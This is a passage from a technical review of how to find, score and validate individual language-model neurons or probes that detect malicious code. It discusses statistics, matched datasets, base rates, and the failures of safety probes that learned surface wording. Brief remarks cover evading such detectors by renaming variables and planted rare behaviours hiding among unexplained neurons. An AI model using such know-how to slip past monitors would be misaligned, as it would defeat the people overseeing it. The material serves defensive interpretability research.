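In the detection test, a judge model received the neuron's description and a passage of text, and predicted whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, but random text makes the test much easier. Suppose a neuron fires on any script that collects files and uploads them, and an agent has wrongly described it as a neuron for malicious code. The passages that activate it are all scripts, while the random ones are mostly news stories, recipes and forum posts, so the judge would get nearly every passage right despite the wrong description. A set of backup scripts would expose the mistake, because the neuron would fire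 on them even though they aren't malicious.

The simulation test is harder to pass with a vague description. A model uses the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where it is strongly active. The researchers ablate the neuron, which damages the predictions of the model containing it, and then measure how much of the damage the estimated activations repair. The descriptions repaired 73% of the damage that the team considered repairable. The share of the total damage repaired is lower if some of it can't be repaired. For example, suppose the ablation raised the loss by 0.010, of which 0.008 was repairable. A typical simulation would then reduce the loss by a little under 0.006.

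This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because a description of the general topic would not be enough to produce roughly the right numbers on the right tokens. But the test covers only strong activations, and a scanner for malicious code must also handle samples on which the neuron fires weakly.

Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The agents had therefore found something that activates these neurons, though other kinds of text may activate them too.

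### What fires a neuron and what it adds

In their work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap examine what a neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They address three old objections to interpreting single neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer, and that facts involve too many neurons to follow.

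They interpret a neuron's output vector with a tool called the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much a small change in each number of one vector changes each number of a later one. The J-lens averages these tables over many token positions, which gives one linear map per layer that turns a vector inside the model into a list of associated words (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*). Some positions are very noisy and corrupt the average, so the lists can contain spurious words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have since made an improved version that mostly discards the worst positions.

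The "John" neuron (number 2760 in layer 28) fires on prompts about both a password cracker and a Gospel author. It looks polysemantic if judged only by these inputs, but its output does the same thing in both cases, which shows why the output matters. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron adds its output vector with the sign reversed. An investigator who put the unreversed vector through the J-lens would read the opposite direction to the one the neuron adds.

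Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can do this in principle because one vector can point partly towards each of two unrelated groups of words. The result concerns what neurons output, so it does not contradict the older finding that they fire on unrelated inputs. The John neuron, for example, would pass this test even though its inputs are unrelated. Output matters most to someone who wants to change what a model writes, but a detector depends on the inputs, so the 1% figure gives little reassurance about using a neuron as one.

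On the second objection, the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An investigator searching for a neuron can therefore compare neurons from different layers by their outputs.

Their answer to the third objection is more mixed. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so facts are indeed distributed. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so an investigator can still follow what the model is doing. If judgments about code work the same way, a model might judge code malicious using neurons for credential files, uploads and hidden text, without having a single neuron for malice.

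### How many neurons per token

Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated a version of the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have no experts and run each full MLP on every token. The study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss as Goodfire and measured how many neurons each model had to keep to stay within that limit.

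Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The same thing happened in the other dense families, although much less sharply in some.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
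|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Which trend matters more depends on the purpose. The falling share supports the idea that a large model uses a select part of itself on each token. The rising count is a problem for explaining a whole prediction neuron by neuron, because nobody can read 286,000 descriptions for one token. It is less of a problem for an investigator studying a single neuron, or the few that matter most for one behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so switching to SAEs may not reduce the count.

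inneratom-ai also questions the 7.8% of neurons that Goodfire kept. Goodfire retained the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When the study ranked all the neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. That is still fairly sparse, so this is a correction to the number more than a refutation.

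Neurons inside an expert receive only the tokens that the router sends there. A neuron that would respond to both code and poetry seems to respond only to code if its expert never receives poetry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with one from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting of tokens. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on the token's identity.

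None of this tests whether each neuron has one main function, because a model could need many neurons per token even if every one of them were readable. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study of Cammarata's 90% estimate, which would address the main claim more directly.

### Readable on which texts?

Any description of a neuron depends on the texts used to find out when it fires. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks what was in Goodfire's collection of prompts and documents, and argues that explanations of familiar text are the least valuable kind. Researchers took up interpretability partly to anticipate behaviour that nobody had seen. The post's proposed standard is whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than reading the prompt.

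It also lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including nonsense, system prompts, strange tokens that cause odd behaviour, puzzles whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and malicious prompts. No experiment supports the objection, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's descriptions fail on any of these. But there is precedent for the worry in 2021 work cited by Shone and Dunlap, in which Bolukbasi and colleagues found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

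If a corpus contains very little malware, an agent might accurately describe a neuron as responding to "scripts that compress and upload files" without ever learning how the neuron behaves on the malware an auditor cares about. Obfuscated code, which an attacker has disguised to hide what it does, is especially likely to differ from anything in a general corpus.

### Objections to the larger claim

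According to the same summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, three researchers doubted that the October essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a coauthor of the transcoder paper, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

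Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not conflict. Someone could correctly label most neurons and still be unable to explain how a model writes a program, just as a list of what every word means does not explain an argument. Cammarata accepts part of this. He has said that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

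*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests how both sides could be partly right. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is much more need for compression, but not in the MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Another is that a Goodfire method for breaking a model's parameters into components found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas one would expect more if each neuron carried several.

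If this is correct, the choice of unit depends on which part of the model is being read. Neurons would be a reasonable way to read the MLPs, but concepts in the residual stream could still lie along overlapping directions that match no neuron. A probe might then detect malicious code very well even if the model has no neuron for it.

### A readable neuron may be the wrong neuron

The case for reading single neurons is much better than it was in 2023. It is strongest for high activations on ordinary text and for what neurons add to the output. But even if Cammarata's estimate is right, it applies only to the neurons a model has. The model learned those because they helped it predict text, so there may not be one that matches a category a security team cares about.

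A model may well have clear, accurately described neurons for shell commands, the word "malware" and paths to credential files. Each could fire on a script that steals credentials, but each would also fire on harmless text. Recursive generalization makes these false positives worse, even where it makes the neuron easier to understand. Suppose a neuron that first detected "payload" in descriptions of exploits grew to cover the payloads of rockets and lorries. We could understand how it developed, but a scanner built on it would flag articles about space launches.

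Model size could matter too. If language models behave like the retrained image models, a small model might have a single neuron for security-related code in general, including patches and advisories, while a large one might have several neurons for particular kinds of attack. An auditor could not assume that a neuron found in one model has a counterpart in the other.

The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and so about 2.7 million poles. If 2–4% of those poles were as obscure as the unexplained ones in Qwen3-32B, roughly 50,000 to 110,000 would be unexplained. That would hardly matter for a general picture of the model, but a rare behaviour that someone has planted could easily go unnoticed among so many.

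Readable neurons let an investigator search a whole model for candidate detectors without training anything new, using a description of each neuron's inputs and a list of the words its output promotes. Shone and Dunlap use this kind of information to select neurons for detecting harmful text. For malicious code, the search should start from both the inputs and the outputs and keep several candidates, since the neuron with the most promising description may detect something else.

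## Finding candidate neurons for malicious code

One way to find candidates is to search existing descriptions of a model's units for words like "malware", but these descriptions can mislead. In Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of units inside open models, one automated label for a learned feature in Gemma-3-12B is "malicious code execution", while another describes the feature as responding to technical accounts of security incidents, such as malware infections. An investigator who read only the first label might use the feature to scan for malicious code and end up flagging news reports of security incidents.

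Starting from code is more direct. The investigator collects malicious and harmless samples, runs them through the model, records how every neuron responds and looks for neurons that respond differently to the two groups. A poor choice at any of these steps can produce a convincing but wrong candidate.

### Choosing the harmless code

A search like this finds whatever separates the two groups, so the harmless samples matter as much as the malicious ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the comparison set is random words, the search may find a neuron for people in general, because few random words name a person. If the comparison set is the names of other people, the search can't distinguish a politician neuron from one that responds to all political content, such as "The Democratic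 Party".

Comparing malicious code with random text will mostly find neurons for code, and comparing it with random programs may find neurons for network access. Each malicious sample therefore needs a harmless partner that does similar things, such as the backup script for the credential-stealing install script. The partners should also match in length, programming language, libraries and style. If most of the malicious scripts import one networking library and few of the harmless ones do, a neuron for that library will look like a malware detector. Comments can mislead in the same way if only the harmless code has them.

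Neurons specific to a programming language are especially easy to mistake for neurons that detect malice. In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2026) looked for neurons specific to each of five languages. In Llama-3.1-8B they found more than 4,600 for Python and 315 for Go, counting units in attention as well as in the MLPs. When they set the Go neurons to zero, the share of Go problems that the model solved within three attempts fell from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its Python results hardly changed. If an investigator compared malicious Python packages with harmless Go programs, thousands of these language neurons might separate the two groups. The model would also handle the samples much worse without them, even though they would have nothing to do with malice.

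Using only Python packages removes most of this problem, but some may remain because a Python file can carry shell commands or JavaScript inside a string. The languages can also rely on the same neurons. Removing the Python neurons from Llama cut its JavaScript results from 40.9% to 9.2%, but doing the same to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B barely affected JavaScript.

Wang, Wei and colleagues, in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes for detecting malicious inputs had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, which explained their poor performance on unfamiliar data. A neuron chosen with similar, poorly matched data could have the same fault.

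### From many activations to one number

A 400-token script gives 400 activations for each neuron, but the search needs a single value per neuron for each script, usually the mean or the maximum.

Suppose a neuron reaches 8 on the five tokens of a 400-token script that send the credentials away and stays at zero elsewhere. Its mean is only 0.1, lower than that of a neuron with an activation of 0.3 on every token of ordinary Python. Its maximum of 8 makes it easy to find. But the maximum can also come from an accidental activation, which is more likely in a longer script. A neuron that fires by accident on one token in a thousand will fire at least once in about a third of 400-token scripts and in 98% of 4,000-token scripts. This is another reason to match scripts for length. The investigator should also record the minimum, because a neuron may respond to malicious code with negative activations.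 Positive and negative activations can cancel out in a mean.

Gurnee and colleagues used the mean when they searched for neurons specific to human and programming languages. The mean suits language because nearly every token of a French document is evidence that it is French. Even then, you can't use it to tell a neuron for French nouns from one for French verbs. For source code, they also skipped the first 50 tokens of each sequence to avoid licence notices. Skipping them would be a bad idea for malware, since the malicious part of a short install script may be in the opening lines.

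Labels on individual statements make the choice less important. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) provides a dataset of malicious Python packages with such labels, covering 47 types of warning sign. With these labels, an investigator can compare a neuron's activations on malicious statements with its activations on the other statements in the same file, which have the same author and much the same style. However, sometimes statements are suspicious only as a sequence, such as when one sends a file away and the next deletes it. A neuron that detects the sequence can't fire until the second statement, so the investigator should also compare whole files.

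### Three ways to score a neuron

The simplest score is the difference between the neuron's mean activation on malicious code and its mean on harmless code:

D = μ_mal − μ_harm

Some neurons have large activations on everything, so a raw difference favours them. *Tripwire*, which searches for neurons that respond to harmful requests, uses Welch's t-test, which divides the difference by its statistical uncertainty:

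t = (μ_mal − μ_harm) / √(s²_mal / n_mal + s²_harm / n_harm)

Here s is the standard deviation of the activations in each group and n is the number of samples. The method then ranks neurons by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful sample has a higher activation than a randomly chosen harmless one. A neuron that doesn't distinguish the groups scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. *Tripwire* keeps only neurons that are more active on the harmful samples. A search for malicious code should also keep neurons with AUROCs well below 0.5, because they may detect it through negative activations.

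These scores are cheap to compute, but they don't show whether the model uses the neuron. Gradient-based attribution gets closer to that question. The investigator asks the model whether a script is malicious and takes y, the model's score for answering "malicious" minus its score for "harmless". The gradient ∂y/∂a is the rate at which y changes when the neuron's activation a changes slightly. For a matched pair of scripts, one version of the score is

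G = (a_mal − a_harm) × ∂y/∂a

averaged over all the pairs. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 6 on malicious code and 1 on harmless code, with a gradient of 0.01. Another has activations of 2 and 1.5, with a gradient of 0.3. The neuron with the larger difference (5 against 0.5) has the smaller attribution (0.05 against 0.15). It may be the better detector, while the other probably matters more to the model's verdict.

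A gradient describes the effect of only small changes, so gradient-based attribution can be wrong about large ones. *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory study of neurons in Gemma-2-2B, found that such a score worked well for choosing candidates but overestimated the effect of larger interventions.

Yin and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying the size of its activation by the size of the gradient of the model's error in predicting the code with respect to that activation. They called a neuron specific to a language if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other. They also tried an older method based only on how often neurons activate in each language. Removing the Python neurons chosen by the older method lowered Llama's Python results by 8%, compared with 83% for those chosen by their own method. Their method chose a larger set of Python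 neurons, but the difference in size was far too small to explain the gap.

*GoodVibe* also uses gradients to choose its "security neurons". Its dataset contains 4,656 pairs of secure and insecure code snippets, each pair written for the same prompt. It selects the 50 units in each layer with the largest average gradients, including attention units, and trains only those units on secure code. Across six models, an automated judge rated 87.5% of the resulting C++ code safe, compared with 50.0% when the researchers tuned the units with the largest activations.

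Tuning randomly chosen units instead cut the C++ result by 24%, which is still well above both the untuned models' 35.1% and the result for the most active units. Much of the improvement therefore came from training on secure code, regardless of which units were tuned. The comparison shows that large activations are a poor basis for choosing units. It doesn't count against the difference of means, since a neuron can be very active on both secure and insecure code. *GoodVibe* also concerns accidental flaws, so its neurons are at most a starting point in a search for malicious code.

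The remaining score is the weight that a probe gives to each neuron. The neurons with the largest weights aren't necessarily the most important, because, as *Tripwire* points out, the data don't determine the weights when there are more neurons than samples. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation, a probe that gives them weights of 1 and 0 makes the same predictions as one that gives them 3 and −2. One layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so many different sets of weights would fit 3,000 training scripts equally well.

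A sparse probe reduces the problem by using at most k neurons. With k = 1 it finds the best single neuron, and with k = 3 it finds three that work well together. A layer that size has about 490 billion possible trios, so Gurnee and colleagues usually started with many neurons and repeatedly dropped those with the smallest weights, retraining the probe each time. For small k they could also use an exact method. A sparse probe can find neurons that are useful only in combination, but it tends to leave out redundant ones. If two neurons respond to the same malware, the probe may keep only one, and the model may still recognise the malware after an investigator disables that neuron.

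| Score | What a high value means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | The neuron responds differently to the two groups | Whether the model uses it; useful combinations |
| Gradient attribution | A small change in activation would change the output | Effects of large changes; neurons with backups |
| Sparse probe weight | The neuron helps predict the label alongside the others chosen | Redundant neurons; whether the model uses it |

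Someone who wants a detector should probably start with the difference of means, and someone who wants to know how the model classifies code should start with attribution. Running both and keeping the best neurons from each, along with a few sparse probes, takes little extra work.

### How many candidates are due to luck?

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the neuron doesn't distinguish malicious scripts from harmless ones. Even if no neuron distinguished them, about 459 would pass a test at p = 0.001 by chance. Someone who read the scripts that activate those neurons most strongly might even find a plausible explanation of what some of them detect.

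The Bonferroni correction, the strictest common remedy, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, a neuron would need a p-value of at most 0.05 / 458,752, or about 0.0000001. That is often too strict for a shortlist, where a few false candidates do little harm because later tests can remove them.

*Tripwire* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth one with 0.05 × k / m, and keeps every neuron up to the last p-value within its limit. For a list of 1,000 neurons from Llama, the 1,000th p-value has to be at most about 0.00011. At that threshold, about 50 neurons would pass by luck, or 5% of the list. If 1,000 neurons were truly selective and the researcher instead used a cutoff of p = 0.001,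 almost a third of the list would be there by luck. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which applies the procedure to groups of neurons, notes that it assumes that the tests are independent. Neurons in the same model often respond to similar things, so the 5% is only a guide.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had not corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper reports a similar test on BERT, a language model, with its weights set at random. Some components of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated "significantly" with whether the review was favourable when the researchers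 did not correct for the number of tests.

A correction removes that result, but the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect is much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network. A neuron in a random network could still respond to a single word, as in the random models that Heap and colleagues studied, and so separate scripts that contain "password" from scripts that don't. An investigator can check for this by repeating the whole search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the best neurons there score as well as the real candidates, the scores are little evidence of what the model has learned.

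### Narrowing the list

A more basic weakness of significance tests is that nearly any difference becomes significant with enough samples. *Tripwire* reports that its harmful and benign prompts differed statistically on almost every neuron. With 1,500 samples in each group, a neuron can pass even the Bonferroni threshold if its mean activations in the two groups differ by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a real difference of that size gives an AUROC of only about 0.55, which is too low for the neuron to be of use as a detector.

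It therefore makes sense to use the significance test only to discard neurons, and to rank the rest by how well they separate the groups. A third set of samples can then remove neurons that respond to something broader than malice. *Tripwire* calculates

ρ = (μ_third − μ_harm) / (μ_mal − μ_harm)

and drops any neuron for which ρ is above 0.5. Its own third set consists of ordinary exam questions. For malicious code, better choices would be administration tools, vulnerable code and articles about malware, with a separate ρ for each. If a neuron's mean activation is 1 on harmless scripts, 5 on malicious ones and 4 on administration tools, ρ is 0.75 and the neuron should go.

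Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score. Administration tools could be just as rare in a random sample of harmless code.

Searching through many neurons also makes the best ones look better than they are. Suppose none of Llama's neurons can detect malicious code, and an investigator tests them all on 100 malicious and 100 harmless scripts. If the neurons behave independently, the best one will have an AUROC of about 0.69 by chance, but only around 0.5 on new scripts. With 1,500 scripts in each group, the best AUROC in the original test would be only about 0.55.

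The investigator should split the data into three parts before starting. The first is for the search, the second is for choosing among the leading candidates, and the third is for a final test, to be used only once the sign, pooling method and threshold for each candidate are fixed. Related samples must stay in the same part. If an attacker uploaded forty near-copies of one package and a random split put some in each part, a neuron that responded only to a single phrase from that package could pass every test. Matched pairs should stay together too.

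A shortlist of a few dozen neurons is manageable. It should include both signs and neurons from several layers. The investigator should also report how many neurons they searched and the rule they used, so that others can judge how much of the result could be due to chance.

### When one neuron is enough

Whether the shortlist should lead to a single neuron depends on how the model represents the concept. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes for more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

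One neuron was often enough to detect a broad property of a passage. One fires on French text, and another fires on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. These neurons had exceptions, which makes it hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neuron, for example, also fires on French names in English text.

Detecting a two-word phrase usually required several neurons. Some neurons seemed to detect "social security" almost perfectly when compared only against phrases that shared one of its words. On a wider range of text, each of them also fired on many unrelated phrases. But those phrases differed from neuron to neuron, so adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else.

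The researchers also looked for a neuron that responds to false statements and didn't find one. Small groups of neurons did poorly, and a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. They thought even that probe was probably detecting unexpected completions more than falsehood.

Malicious code seems unlikely to be recognisable from almost any line, as French and Go are. It may be more like falsehood, since it depends on how the code relates to something outside the text. It could also be a combination of simpler things, such as credential files and uploads. Gurnee and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model might represent a living female soccer player with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer".

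If a probe with three neurons does much better than a probe with one, the investigator should look at when each neuron fires. If only one fires on any given sample, each may respond to a different kind of malware. If they fire together, they may represent parts of a combination, or be polysemantic neurons that are reliable only as a group. Their activations on unrelated text can help distinguish these possibilities.

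### A search for malware neurons

In *Which Neurons Detect Malicious Code?*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) searched for the MLP neurons most responsible for detecting malware in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-v0.3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used 1,500 malicious and 1,500 benign packages from PyPI.

Dao and colleagues distinguished facilitating neurons, which help the model detect malware, from inhibiting neurons, which hinder it. Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for other tasks in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*. When Dao and colleagues amplified the facilitating neurons and suppressed the inhibiting ones, accuracy sometimes rose. When they did the reverse, the model's predictions collapsed towards a single class, so it gave much the same answer whatever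 the package contained. The size and consistency of these effects depended heavily on the model.

This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the neurons changed the verdicts, but it doesn't show what the neurons do. Ryan and colleagues found that language models catch most malicious packages but also flag many benign ones. Suppose a model flags 95% of malicious packages and 40% of benign ones, for an accuracy of 77.5% on a balanced set. Changing a few neurons that merely make "malicious" a less likely answer might lower those rates to 90% and 15%. Accuracy would rise to 87.5%, even if none of those neurons responded to malware. Pushing the same neurons too far could also make the model give the same answer every time. To find out whether the neurons detect malware, a researcher would have to check whether their activations separate malicious packages from benign ones.

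Despite the paper's title, Dao and colleagues attribute the behaviour to a set of neurons, and their result doesn't show that any one of them detects malicious code. A set can be effective even if every neuron in it is a poor detector alone. The set may also be only part of the mechanism, since a search of MLP neurons leaves out attention heads.

The three models also represented malware detection differently within their MLP layers, so an auditor would have to repeat the search for each new model.

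## Testing whether a candidate detects the concept

A shortlisted neuron has separated malicious scripts from harmless ones on the samples that put it on the list. To find out whether it does so on other samples, the investigator runs it on the files held back for the final test, with its sign, pooling method and threshold fixed in advance. There are four possible results for each file. The neuron can flag a malicious file (a true positive, TP) or miss it (a false negative, FN), and it can flag a harmless file (a false positive, FP) or leave it alone (a true negative, TN). Three measures follow from the counts:

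recall = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

Recall is the share of malicious files that the neuron flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, so it matters most to the people who have to review them. Many papers report F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when both precision and recall are high.

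### When malicious files are rare

Suppose a neuron has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and one file in 10,000 is malicious. A million files then include 100 malicious ones, of which the neuron flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, or 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged files are malicious, a precision of about 0.9%.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on how common malicious files are, even though the neuron itself stays the same:

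| Malicious files | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 1 in 11 | 90.5% | 0.93 |
| 1 in 74 (the estimate for PyPI) | 56.5% | 0.71 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.02 |

Published precision figures also need adjusting for how rare harmful prompts are. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a classifier reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations had a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.985 on the WildJailbreak dataset. If half the test prompts were harmful, those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. With one harmful prompt in 10,000, the classifier's precision would be about 3%.

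A detector with a precision of 0.9% can still be useful as a first filter. In the example above, it would miss only five of the malicious files, and a slower and more accurate check would have to examine 10,094 files instead of a million. But if every alarm goes straight to a human analyst, about 99 out of every 100 files the analyst reviews will be harmless.

AUROC measures only how well a neuron ranks malicious files above harmless ones. It doesn't depend on a threshold or on the proportion of malicious files, so it is a good way to compare candidates. But a neuron with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at the very low false-positive rates that matter here. If a neuron's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUROC of 0.99 means that it catches about 83% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about a third at 0.01%.

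Low false-positive rates are also hard to measure. An investigator who sees no false alarms among n harmless files can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. With 100 harmless files, that limit is 3%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the investigator would need about 30,000 harmless files with no false alarms. Near-copies shouldn't count towards that total.

### Hard test sets

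A large random sample of harmless code mostly contains files that look nothing like malware. The investigator therefore also needs smaller test sets, each designed to separate malicious code from something that tends to accompany it.

| Test set | Bad result | What the neuron may be detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Security tools, such as port scanners | It fires | Attack techniques, whoever uses them |
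| Malware analyses in prose | It fires | The topic of computer security |
| Harmless code with the same calls | It fires | An operation, such as uploading files |
| Malicious code in another language or style | It stays silent | The names or syntax in the original samples |
| New malware families | It stays silent | Details of particular attacks |

The investigator should report the result for each kind of file separately. If 20 of 1,000 harmless files are administration tools, and the neuron fires on all 20 and none of the others, its overall false-positive rate is only 2%. At a company that writes almost only administration tools, the rate would be close to 100%.

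A neuron that also fires on prose about malware can still be useful if the investigator applies it only to code, although a harmless antivirus program may contain descriptions of malware in its comments and data. Failures on security tools are harder to judge because a penetration-testing tool and malware can contain the same function. If an expert who reads only the file can't tell them apart either, the problem is the test or the label "malicious", and finding a better neuron wouldn't fix it.

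An investigator can test whether a neuron's response depends on coding style by rewriting the same attack. *Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious package that puts data from several directories, including the one that holds SSH keys, into a variable called "ploads" and sends it to an outside server. A neuron could respond to the variable's name, the directory path or the network request. Changing these one at a time shows which the response depends on. If renaming "ploads" to "settings" stops the neuron from activating, an attacker could quickly evade detection by making the same change.

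To test whether a candidate neuron detects new malware families, it is better to split the samples by date than at random. Ideally, the test packages should be newer than the model's training data, which may include public reports that name older packages as malicious. A neuron that responds to the name of a notorious package could do very well on old malware but miss new malware.

### Probes that learned the wording

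Wang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on probes that detect malicious prompts. They trained the probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using the last layer's activations at each prompt's final token. Accuracy was almost always above 98% on unseen prompts from the datasets used in training.

The probes did very badly on other datasets. One probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected 29% of the harmful prompts in one new dataset and 41.7% in another, and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts in a third. Across the seven models, the probes detected between 0% and 43% of new harmful prompts.

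The original test was too easy, since a naive Bayes classifier, which counts words or short phrases and has no access to the model, reached accuracies of 84–100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. A malicious-code neuron needs a similar baseline. If counting words like "subprocess" and "base64" separates the test files just as well, the neuron's score is no evidence that it detects more than such words.

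Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while preserving their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified 63–92% of these prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly, which suggests that the probes had been responding to the phrasing. They also responded to single words, flagging 40–80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

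An investigator can adapt this experiment to code by changing a credential-stealing script so that it saves the owner's files to the owner's backup, while keeping its length, structure and most of its calls. A neuron that still fires probably responds to the script's form.

These results are strong evidence that the probes learned superficial patterns from their training data. They are weaker evidence that the activations contain nothing better, because the probes could fit that data well using superficial patterns alone. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can also fall either because a probe no longer separates the classes or because its scores have all shifted down on the new data.

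*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) partly addresses both problems. Its probes were trained on XSTest, a dataset in which alarming words appear in both safe and unsafe prompts. They scored an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931 for four models, against 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so they had learned something beyond the words.

The gap was smaller on a second dataset, OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. The probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless prompts written to sound harmful. Better training data seems to help, but the probes still confused apparent harm with real harm.

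A search through the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons may pick one that happens to match a quirk of the investigator's dataset. This can happen even though a neuron's weights are already fixed, so it can't learn those quirks as a probe can.

### A written description is a hypothesis

An investigator can avoid that problem by choosing neurons from written descriptions of what they respond to, without any labelled samples. But the descriptions may be wrong, so they need testing too.

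The two Neuronpedia labels for the Gemma-3-12B feature, "malicious code execution" and accounts of security incidents, show the difficulty. The feature most strongly promotes next tokens such as "malware", "ransomware", "phishing" and "scammers". These words are common in writing about cybercrime, and phishing and scams needn't involve malicious code. The labels may not conflict, since security bulletins often warn that a flaw allows the execution of malicious code.

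The feature is active on 0.429% of tokens in a large general collection of text, or about one token in 233. Malicious code is presumably much rarer than that there, so most of the feature's activations are probably on something else. A small experiment could help decide between the labels by testing the feature on a credential stealer with no comments and a news report about ransomware. The feature should activate only on the credential stealer if it detects malicious code itself, and only on the news report if it responds to accounts of security incidents.

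Bolukbasi and colleagues described this problem in 2021 as an "interpretability illusion" in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated a neuron in one collection of text often suggested a clear concept, but the top sentences from another collection could suggest a different concept just as clearly, partly because each collection covered only a narrow range of possible sentences. A collection of malware is narrow in the same way, so a neuron's top examples from it will all be malware, whatever the neuron responds to.

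Automated scoring makes descriptions easier to check. In 2023 Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 and then predict the neurons' activations from the descriptions. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

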